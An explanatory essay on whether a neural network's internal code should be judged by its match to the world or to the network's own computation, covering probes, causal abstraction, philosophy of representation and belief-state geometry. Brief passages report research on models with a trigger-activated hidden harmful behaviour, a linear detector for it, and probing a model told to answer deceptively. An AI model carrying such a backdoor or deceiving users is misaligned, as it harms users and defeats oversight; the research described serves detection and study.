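# Should a neural network's internal code be judged by its match to the world or by its match to the network's own computation?

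## Two standards for judging a network's internal code

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The results of those steps depend on numbers called weights. Engineers set up a training procedure that adjusts the weights over very many examples until the outputs are good, rather than choosing the weights themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

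A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean, and they use two tests of whether they have succeeded. The first compares the numbers with the world by checking whether things that are close together in reality are also close together inside the network. The second compares a description of the numbers with the network's own next steps by checking whether the description identifies what those steps use. The tests often agree, so they are easy to confuse, but when they disagree, the choice between them matters to anyone who has to build, check or repair the network.

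### Activations, features and probes

The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. They come in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it with its weights and hands on a new list, and a list of n numbers marks a point in a space of n dimensions. The network's internal code is the way this point moves as the subject of the input changes. (Whether a code also deserves the name "representation" is a further question, on which philosophers have set conditions.)

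Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. This is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Write h₀ for the starting numbers. Each layer k adds an attention term aₖ, which moves information between tokens, and a term mₖ, which works on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

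h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

A feature is a direction or region in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens such directions to sliders. A furry animal in the input pushes the "furriness" slider up. A network can have more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, a reading along direction 1 returns 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

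All this makes a learned code quite unlike a notation such as sheet music, whose inventors chose the signs and could explain them. Nobody chose the signs in a residual stream, and it has no natural axes along which to look for them, because rotating every list of numbers in the stream, and rotating the weights that read and write it to match, leaves the network's computation unchanged. An investigator therefore has to find the signs as well as their meanings, and Barez and colleagues allow that some of the meanings may have no natural description in human language.

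Investigators study a network's internal code with two basic tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Since a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise, a careful study also trains one on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. An intervention changes an activation or a weight while the network runs, to see how the output changes. The investigator can erase a direction w found by a probe, by replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / |w|²)w, or can copy in part of an activation from a run on a different input. A probe shows that information is present, but testing whether later steps use it takes an intervention. If the output doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the information is unused, since later steps may use a second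 copy of it.

### The world standard

By the world standard, a code is good if the relations among the network's internal states mirror the relations among the things its data are about. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this precise. Let W be the world, or the part of it that matters, and let α be the process that turns it into data X, such as a camera or a crowd of people writing reviews. The network maps X to outputs Y. Cut it in the middle, so that f₁ runs from the data to the activations Z and f₂ from the activations to the output. Then Z contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that for every state w of the world

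φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

There are two ways to get M, and both must give the same result. One is to simplify the world directly, as when somebody draws the floor plan of a room. The other is to run data from the world through half of the network and read the floor plan off the activations. If the results match, M is a structure-preserving image of the world that omits much of the detail.

The word "simple" matters most, because without it anyone could pick an arbitrary g and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. In practice g is usually a linear probe. φ often can't be defined mathematically, so Li and colleagues accept functions that a person can understand or carry out as a labeller, and concede that this class is vague. Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer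 was pleased. Here M is the reviewer's sentiment, g depends only on that neuron, and φ is the judgement of a human labeller.

A world model in this bare sense can still be trivial or idle, so the definition comes with further conditions:

- It is *learned* if no comparably simple function reads M straight off the input. Otherwise the data contained the model from the start.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function reads M off the output. Finding sentiment inside a network whose task is to report sentiment is no surprise.
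- It is *causal* if M determines some varying aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues fixed their neuron at zero and got negative reviews, then fixed it at one and got positive ones.
- It is *causally complete* if M determines the entire output, which the sentiment neuron does not.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will offer nothing better.

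Good performance is not one of the definition's criteria. A lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game. The definition doesn't cover actions either. In the fuller sense common in work on planning, a world model also has internal transitions that follow those of the domain.

### The computation standard

Li and colleagues imagine activations that split into two parts, with a world model in one part while f₂ uses only the other. A probe would find the world model, but the finding would explain nothing about the output. By the computation standard, a description of the code is right if it names the variables that the network's later steps (here, f₂) use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, makes the same distinction between "features of the activations", which account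 for the statistical patterns in a layer's numbers, and "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

Causal abstraction is the usual way to formalize a match to the network's own computation. It holds when interventions on a network change its output as interventions on a simpler algorithm would predict. In one task from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, a language model has to answer whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The obvious algorithm checks the price against each bound and answers yes if both checks succeed. An investigator who suspects that certain activations carry the result of the lower-bound check can run the model on one question, replace those activations with the ones from a run on another question, and see whether the model's answer matches the one the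 algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps where the two answers match measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

### Three cities

An invented example shows how the two standards differ. A network receives the names of two cities and answers only which lies further north. It handles Oslo (60° N, 11° E), Madrid (40° N, 4° W) and Cairo (30° N, 31° E). Suppose that after training it represents each city by its latitude alone, as 60, 40 or 30, and that a later step subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. This code contains everything the task requires but omits longitude.

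This code perfectly matches the north–south positions of cities, but not their positions on a map. If we treat degrees as a flat grid, Madrid is 25 from Oslo and about 36 from Cairo, yet in the code it is 20 from Oslo and only 10 from Cairo. So we can't apply the world standard until we specify which part of the world the code should match. By the computation standard, the description "latitude" is right, because when we change Madrid's value from 40 to 70, the network places Madrid north of Oslo, as the description predicts.

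A second network could store two numbers per city, (60, 11), (40, −4) and (30, 31), while its later step still subtracts only the first numbers. A linear probe would recover longitude without error, and the distances between the pairs would match the map. But replacing Oslo's 11 with 150 would change none of the network's answers.

| | Code 60, 40, 30 | Code with longitude added but unread |
|---|---|---|
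| Mirrors north–south position | yes | yes |
| Mirrors positions on the map | no | yes |
| "Latitude" names what the later step reads | yes | yes |
| "Latitude and longitude" names what the later step reads | no | no |

The world standard, applied to the map, ranks the second code higher. The computation standard yields the same description for both networks.

Adding a causal condition to the world standard reduces this gap but does not eliminate it. In the second network, the full map position is causally complete in Li and colleagues' sense, because both coordinates of both cities are enough to work out the answer. The condition requires only that M contain enough information to do this, so M can include an idle coordinate and still meet it. Meeting the computation standard also requires testing the parts of M separately and dropping those that do nothing.

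The example also shows why probes have to be simple. Even the first code gives each city its own number, so a flexible probe could learn that 60 means Oslo and return 11° E, a longitude that would come from the probe rather than the code.

Trained networks can also contain information that has little effect on their output, much like the unread longitude. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks cut an image into patches and give each patch its own vector. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from the object patches, yet replacing their activations did change the answer.

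In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model follows an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, against 6 per cent for an equal number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. On held-out statements, shared features still flipped more answers than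 probe-only ones, but the gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the gap. The result also comes from only one probe at one layer of one model.

A network can also compute with something that hardly shows in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues warn in *Representation biases* (2025) that simple, linear properties may take up more of a network's activations than complicated ones, and do so more consistently. If so, an analysis that looks for the largest patterns will miss part of the computation. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, in which the visible pattern has almost nothing to do with the calculation.

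### What the data already contain

A code can also mirror data statistics, meaning regularities in the training data such as which words occur together. These are easy to mistake for either of the other two. Suppose a third network scores each of the invented cities by how often its name appears near the word "snow" and gets 90, 20 and 1. It answers all three comparisons correctly, and its numbers rise with latitude. Its later step also uses them, so an intervention confirms that they matter. Only a new case, such as a ski town in the Andes, would show that the numbers track mentions near "snow" rather than latitude.

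Real text is full of such stand-ins. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear model of relations like country and capital. Plain linear summaries of these counts come very close to the word codes of GloVe, a well-known method for turning words into vectors. Finding geography in a language model's activations therefore does not by itself show that the network learned it. Their other example, from physics, is a system with n hidden dimensions from which a single number is recorded at each moment. By a theorem of Floris Takens, under mild conditions, any 2n + 1 successive readings together contain a smoothly deformed copy of the whole system. A network that only stored recent readings would seem to have reconstructed the hidden dynamics, and the "learned" condition exists to handle cases like these.

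Statistical structure in the data can also be mistaken for part of the network's computation. The Apollo Research post describes a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although every pair in the data falls on one intricate curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think the network learned it, though no step of the computation uses it. It is not settled how much of the data's structure networks do use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that they often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, but leaves open which ones.

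### Two senses of "should"

Asking what a code should match can mean asking what code a designer should want, or what an investigator should measure in an existing network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, helps separate these questions. It distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for some goal, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. Usefulness depends on the goal, so a rat in a maze needs detail about the texture of the walls only if its task is to climb out.

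For a designer, the right standard depends on the network's later tasks. A network that only ever has to tell north from south doesn't need to encode longitude, but if someone may later retrain it to compare east and west, longitude is useful even if the original network never used it. Retraining needs only the right information in a usable format. Tidiness alone is a poor guide to how well a code will suit new tasks. Baker and colleagues cite work by Montero and colleagues in which codes that kept separate properties in separate dimensions did not necessarily generalize better to new combinations of those properties.

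The right measurement depends on the decision the investigator has to make, such as whether to trust the network in situations nobody has tested. The second city network cannot answer questions about east and west, though somebody who found its map might expect it to. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on five language tasks. They changed details that should not matter, for example by replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which answers would still be correct. Their best method checked whether the model still computed the variables of the known algorithm. It raised the average score (the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one) by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, and the advantage was clearest on the changed inputs. The method requires somebody to have already found at least part of the algorithm.

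A monitor can detect a danger without explaining what causes it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switched on. A linear detector, built from a few unrelated yes-or-no exchanges about doing something dangerous, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a ranking score above 99 per cent. Apollo Research cautions in its post that a feature without a clean causal link to the computation may mislead a monitor. Both views seem right, because a detector can serve as an alarm for as long as it correlates with the danger, but its accuracy doesn't show how long that will be.

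Editing a network requires meeting the computation standard, because changing a number that no later step uses has no effect. Meeting that standard may not be enough, though. Barez and colleagues note that other components can make up for the one an editor has changed. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write on and several read from, so an editor may have to make the same correction in more than one place.

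The world standard can be enough for someone who wants to learn about the domain itself, such as a scientist who has trained a network on measurements that nobody fully understands. The owner of the second city network could learn from it where Oslo lies on the map, even though the network never uses the longitude. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the finding is due to the network or to its data, except that a simpler analysis of the data might have given the same answer.

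## When a match to the world or to an algorithm means something

Both standards depend on matching a network's internal states to something, either the world or an algorithm. Philosophers worried about such matches long before there were neural networks to examine, because people can find a match almost anywhere if they are free to decide what corresponds to what. Conceptual arguments can't show what a particular network does, but they can show that a proposed test is uninformative because every network would pass it.

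### Four numbers and four cities

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that science would then give us almost no knowledge. Any collection with enough members has some set of relations with the structure in question, so if we learn only that a collection has that structure, we learn little more than how many members it has.

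Any four different numbers, even random ones, can be made to match the north-south order of four cities if we are free to choose which number goes with which city. Suppose a network's internal numbers are 0.3 for Oslo, 0.9 for Madrid, 0.5 for Cairo and 0.1 for Quito. The cities are listed from north to south, but the numbers do not steadily decrease. One of the 24 possible pairings gives 0.9 to Oslo, 0.5 to Madrid, 0.3 to Cairo and 0.1 to Quito, and under that pairing a larger number always means a more northerly city.

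If we can also choose the relation among the numbers, we can make all 24 pairings work. For example, we can keep the network's own pairing and define one number as "outranking" another whenever its city lies further north. Then 0.3 outranks 0.9, 0.9 outranks 0.5, and 0.5 outranks 0.1, so the ranking mirrors the map perfectly. This relation is just a list of six pairs copied from an atlas, but the bare idea of mirroring doesn't exclude it.

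The trick stops working once we fix both choices, so that each number belongs to the city whose name produced it and the relation is "larger than". The network then fails, and a network with random numbers would pass only once in 24 tries, or once in 3,628,800 with ten cities.

### Simple maps and exploited matches

One remedy is to allow only simple maps between the network and the world, as Li and colleagues do in their definition of a world model. But even requiring a linear map is less restrictive than it seems. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term can normally fit any values for 1,001 points. It could fit the true latitudes of 1,001 cities, and it could fit the same latitudes equally well if they were shuffled among the cities. The two probes would differ in accuracy only on cities they were not trained on.

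The other remedy is to require that the system exploit the match. The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed this idea in 2014 and called it "exploitable isomorphism". An isomorphism is a pairing that preserves relations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on Shea's work and separates two conditions.

The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to respond to the relation among the internal states. Shea's counterexample is the colour of neurons. If neurons differ slightly in hue, some pairing of neurons with objects in the environment will make the hues mirror a relation among those objects, but no process in the brain responds to differences in hue between neurons. The longitude in the second city network also fails this requirement, because no later processing uses it.

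The second condition, success relevance, requires that the system's success at its task depend on how closely its internal relations match the external ones. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the brain computes with the distances between its states, their match to the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

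Place cells in the rat's hippocampus are the standard example of a match that may meet both conditions. Each cell fires mainly at one familiar location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. In several models of route planning, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through the connections between these cells, without the rat having to visit the places. If those models are right, a rat whose connections matched the maze less well would choose worse routes.

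### A model that has met only text

Many language models take in and produce only text and, apart from human feedback, learn only from text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such models to an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

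Williams asks whether structural matches could supply the connection. He begins with matches researchers have found. Abdou and colleagues, for instance, compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard chart of perceived colours, and found a modest but statistically significant resemblance. Such a resemblance could be a coincidence, or it could be a by-product if the model exploits only how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy", and that usage happens to mirror the colours.

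Williams then looks for causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models that answer questions about capital cities, and found that certain layers turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activations. When they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". If so, the model's processing responds to a relation between activations, as causal sensitivity requires.

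Success relevance is harder, because it depends on what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams uses the model's history to decide which task counts, in line with a common view in the philosophy of biology. On that view, frogs succeed when they catch food, not merely when they snap at small dark moving things, because the habit persisted only because those things were usually food.

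For a language model, the counterpart of that history is training. Pre-training rewards predicting the likely next word, whether or not the resulting statement is true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true or helpful, so a model with both kinds of training can have the task of getting facts right. Williams allows that a model with pre-training alone might still represent more than words, since it might work out the real capital as a step towards predicting what a writer with poor geography would say. He claims that having contact only with text doesn't rule out representing the world, and that we need experiments to find out whether a given model does.

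He proposes an experiment that adjusts a layer's activations in two ways, once to match the real relations more closely and once to match the word statistics more closely, to see which helps more. The relations and the statistics can differ, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. "Helps" means giving likelier words higher probability if the model has only had pre-training, and giving more true answers if it was trained on ratings for truth.

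Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates, and the models got much worse at naming the right country. Pushing towards those values helped only a little. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have scored them on giving likely answers rather than true ones. The researchers also never tried the rival test of pushing the activations towards word statistics. The result therefore supports causal sensitivity but doesn't settle success relevance.

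If what a model represents depends on its training history, two models with identical weights could represent different things because one learned from ratings and the other from predicting text. No probe or intervention could detect the difference. An investigator can ignore it when predicting what a model will do next, but not when judging whether the model's answer was a mistake.

### How much the word "representation" demands

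Whether a code counts as a representation depends partly on how strictly the word is defined. Baker and colleagues turn their distinctions between carrying, usable and used information into three levels. At Level 1, carrying information is enough, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2 the information must also be useful or usable, and at Level 3 the system must use it. The unread longitude in the second city network can reach Level 2 but not Level 3, because the network doesn't use it.

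The levels differ in how they account for error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system carries as much information as before. Level 1 provides no way to describe the visual system as misrepresenting where the cup is. Level 2 does, by specifying a task. If a brain area's job is to detect people, its response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face is a mistake, rather than a correct report of "a face or an outlet". At Level 3, investigators trace a particular error to the state that caused it.

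Baker and colleagues insist that the levels serve different purposes and that a higher level is not necessarily better. For example, a traveller who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it can't yet use it to follow a conversation. An analysis at Level 3 would miss the stored phrase, although it may matter a great deal once the traveller starts to learn the language. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a demanding standard because they want to explain behaviour. They require that a state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Anyone who reports that a network "represents" something should specify which of these requirements the evidence meets.

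A related dispute is whether networks discover existing patterns or construct codes that are merely useful. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) sorted five papers by their implicit answer. Three treated representations as constructions that depend on the model and its training, and none treated them as real structures in nature. A sample of five papers classified by one reader is weak evidence about the field. Culcu also draws a useful prediction from the dispute, that networks of different designs should converge on similar codes if they discover real patterns. Convergence would not be decisive, though, because it might only reflect similar statistics in the networks' training data.

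Baker and colleagues think there is little point in asking in general whether brains "really have" representations once we see how many things the word can mean. The remaining question is whether a system really has the structure that a given description attributes to it. It applies equally to descriptions of a network's computation and descriptions of how the network represents the world.

### Swapping a value between two runs

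An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of a network into another, as in the price task of Huang and colleagues. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an investigator proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The investigator runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and it returns 6. The investigator then runs it on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations that supposedly hold a + b, which should stand for 9. Finally, the investigator repeats the first run with these activations in place of the original ones. If the proposal is right, the network should add 9 to the original 3 and return 12.

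An answer of 6 would suggest that the swapped activations carried nothing the later steps use, and an answer of 15 would suggest that they carried the whole second sum. An answer of 12 doesn't prove that they held a + b, because the network would also return 12 if they held b + c (11 plus the original 1) or a + c (10 plus the original 2). Swapping in activations from a run on 4, 5 and 10 would distinguish these cases. The answer would still be 12 if the activations held a + b, but 16 if they held either of the other sums. Investigators use many swaps to rule out such alternatives.

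Causal abstraction is the general relation that such swaps test. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. Geiger and colleagues require that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left side of the equation, the investigator intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the investigator translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm, and the two results must agree. This equation has the same form as the one for a world model, in which two routes from the world to its simplified image had to agree. It also has the same gap, because it doesn't limit how complicated τ may be.

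### Any network, any algorithm

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how much a permissive map allows. Each of two pairs of objects is either "same" or "different", and the task is to say whether both pairs get the same verdict. The obvious algorithm judges each pair and compares the verdicts. The circuit instead judges the first pair, separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and outputs that answer. No single part of it holds a verdict on the second pair. But we can define a new variable that is 1 whenever the first verdict and the final answer agree, and on every ordinary run this variable equals the verdict on the second pair. With the variables redrawn this way, the circuit counts as following the obvious algorithm.

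If an investigator overwrites the circuit's result for the first pair, the output doesn't change, because the last step reads only the finished answer. To get the change in output that the algorithm implies, the investigator also has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute that answer. The definition permits this, but many people would feel that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

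Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If there is no limit on the maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer still contains everything about the input.
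- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how a map can produce a spurious match. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. After a swap, it can translate back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice for language models.

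They then trained such maps. In one task, a model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, which was a small invertible neural network, models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. After training, the two smaller models still matched it, but less accurately. The largest model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, yet with an eight-layer map it matched the algorithm nearly perfectly from the start.

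A perfect score for a network that has learned nothing must come from the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This seems much more sensible, but they admit that it doesn't give them a principled reason to prefer linear maps. In some cases the score was higher than the model's own, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

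Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on naive accounts of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts and their causal relations must correspond to those of the computation. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the parts can be chosen freely. Geiger and colleagues would keep the permissive definition as a minimal sense of "implements", because an investigator can use even a contrived map to control the network, but they hold that not all such maps are explanatory.

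They think a good explanation predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has examined. If a child really compares pairs by judging each one first, she should also manage pairs of up and down arrows, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A map unrelated to how the system works gives no reason to expect this. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply, since the score was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map. Their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't establish whether anyone could learn the map from limited data or whether it would work on new inputs.

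This reply makes generalization part of the test, but it doesn't say which maps to try. Linear maps are too restrictive for some networks. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction identified the symbol and its order of magnitude gave the position, which no linear map captures. Linear maps can also be too flexible. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the investigator was looking for. In one task, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, which are more restricted, missed meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

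As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under every intervention doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To establish that, the investigator has to assign each variable its own separate block of the network's activations. An engineer who wants to repair one step without disturbing the others needs this stricter kind of match.

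### Whether content is only a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan, whose recent book is *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), would separate the two standards more sharply. On her view, a computational theory explains an ability by specifying which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. Descriptions of what the internal states represent are a gloss that scientists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. The first city network subtracts one number from another and checks the sign. If it were given the heights of mountains instead of latitudes, the same step would show which mountain was taller. On Egan's view, "latitude" would be our label for one use of the mechanism, and applying the world standard would mean judging that label.

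The best answer to Egan starts from mistakes. If the network has the wrong number for Madrid and so puts Madrid north of Oslo, its subtraction is still correct. We can say it made a mistake only if the number was supposed to be Madrid's latitude. Egan can reply that our interests set that standard. But training corrected the network whenever its answers disagreed with the cities' real positions, and would have produced different numbers if the cities had been elsewhere. So the numbers' relation to latitude is part of why the network has them, however anyone later interprets them. This is Shea's and Williams's appeal to history again, and it seems right but incomplete.

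Training history can tie a network's numbers only to whatever the training signal was based on. If the correct answers had come from counts of how often each city appears near the word "snow", the same reasoning would tie the numbers to those counts. Even a long history may fit more than one description. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a frog's visual system represents food or small moving objects, decades after finding the neurons involved. When history fits several descriptions, the choice among them may well be a gloss in Egan's sense.

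An investigator can test whether a network subtracts without taking a side in this debate. Newman's objection and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues still apply, and together they show that neither standard is a test until the investigator limits the allowed maps. That means choosing the kind of map before looking at the results, trying it on inputs not used to fit it, and running the same procedure on a network with random weights. The arguments don't establish one right limit for every network, so a report of a match must state the kind of map used and the score that the same kind of map reached on the random network.

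## Proofs about prediction and action, and tests of them

Proofs offer some protection against maps chosen to suit the result. If a proof shows that every network that does a task well must contain certain information, an investigator can identify that information before looking inside a network, and then check for it. Researchers have proved results of this kind for predicting sequences and for acting to reach goals.

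### Beliefs about a hidden source

Suppose a source emits a string of 0s and 1s and is in one of two hidden states, "high" or "low". It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 when high and 0.3 when low. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. Such a source is a hidden Markov model. An ideal predictor is given all these probabilities and the symbols, but not the states.

The predictor starts at 50/50 and receives a 1. The chance that the source was high and emitted a 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance that it was low and emitted a 1 is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. So the probability that it was high is 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. The source may have switched since then, so the probability that it is high now is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability of another 1 is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

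The pair (0.682, 0.318) is the predictor's belief state, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states of the source, given what it has seen so far. ("Belief" implies nothing about minds here.) To write the update in general, let η be the belief state and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. When the predictor sees x, its new belief state is

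η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, ηT⁽¹⁾ is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318) again.

A belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use this property as the definition. A summary b of the tokens X₁ to X_t is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the later tokens,

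E[f(later tokens) | b] = E[f(later tokens) | X₁, …, X_t].

Someone who has only the summary can then predict as well as someone who remembers the entire past. The entire past also meets this definition, since a belief state has to be sufficient but does not have to be short.

The source in the example has only two states, but the belief about it can take many values. After a 1 and then a 0, the probability of "high" is 0.404, while after a 0 and then a 1 it is 0.505. Each further symbol can split every value in two, so ten symbols can lead to up to 1,024 different beliefs. A predictor has only the past symbols, which don't identify the current state, so the world standard should compare its code with these beliefs rather than with the state itself.

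### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained transformers contain this pattern. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three kinds of token. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The researchers calculated the ideal belief after every possible sequence and plotted the points. The points formed a fractal, a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the updates repeatedly map the triangle into itself.

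They then trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, to predict the next token in sequences of ten tokens. It was never given the hidden states. After training, they fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the ideal beliefs, and the mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

A linear map from 64 dimensions can normally fit only 65 points to arbitrary targets. Mess3 has 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens, so the map is unlikely to have created the pattern by itself. Shai and colleagues also fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and the fractal was still clear. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and networks that predicted better had smaller errors in their belief geometry.

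However, Mess3 has a weakness as a test. The probabilities of the three possible next tokens already determine the belief, so a network that stored only its forecast of the next token would show much the same fractal. Such a world model would not count as emergent under Li and colleagues' conditions, because a simple function could compute it from the output.

### Different beliefs behind the same forecast

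A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this forever. Suppose a predictor has correctly identified the latest bit as the first of a triple. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after a 0, the next two bits will be 00 or 11, while after a 1, they will be 01 or 10. The predictor's beliefs in these two cases therefore give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the next pair.

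This source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these states in a trained transformer's code and compared them with the distances between the ideal beliefs. The two sets of distances matched closely, with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is perfect). The R² was only 0.31 when they used the distances between next-token forecasts instead, so the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output.

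Training can favor keeping distinctions that don't matter for the current prediction, because it scores the network at every position in the sequence and those distinctions may matter for a later token. A recurrent network carries only its current state from one token to the next. A result that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 implies that such a network can't predict as well as possible unless that state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. The consequence for transformers is less clear, because a transformer can go back to earlier tokens.

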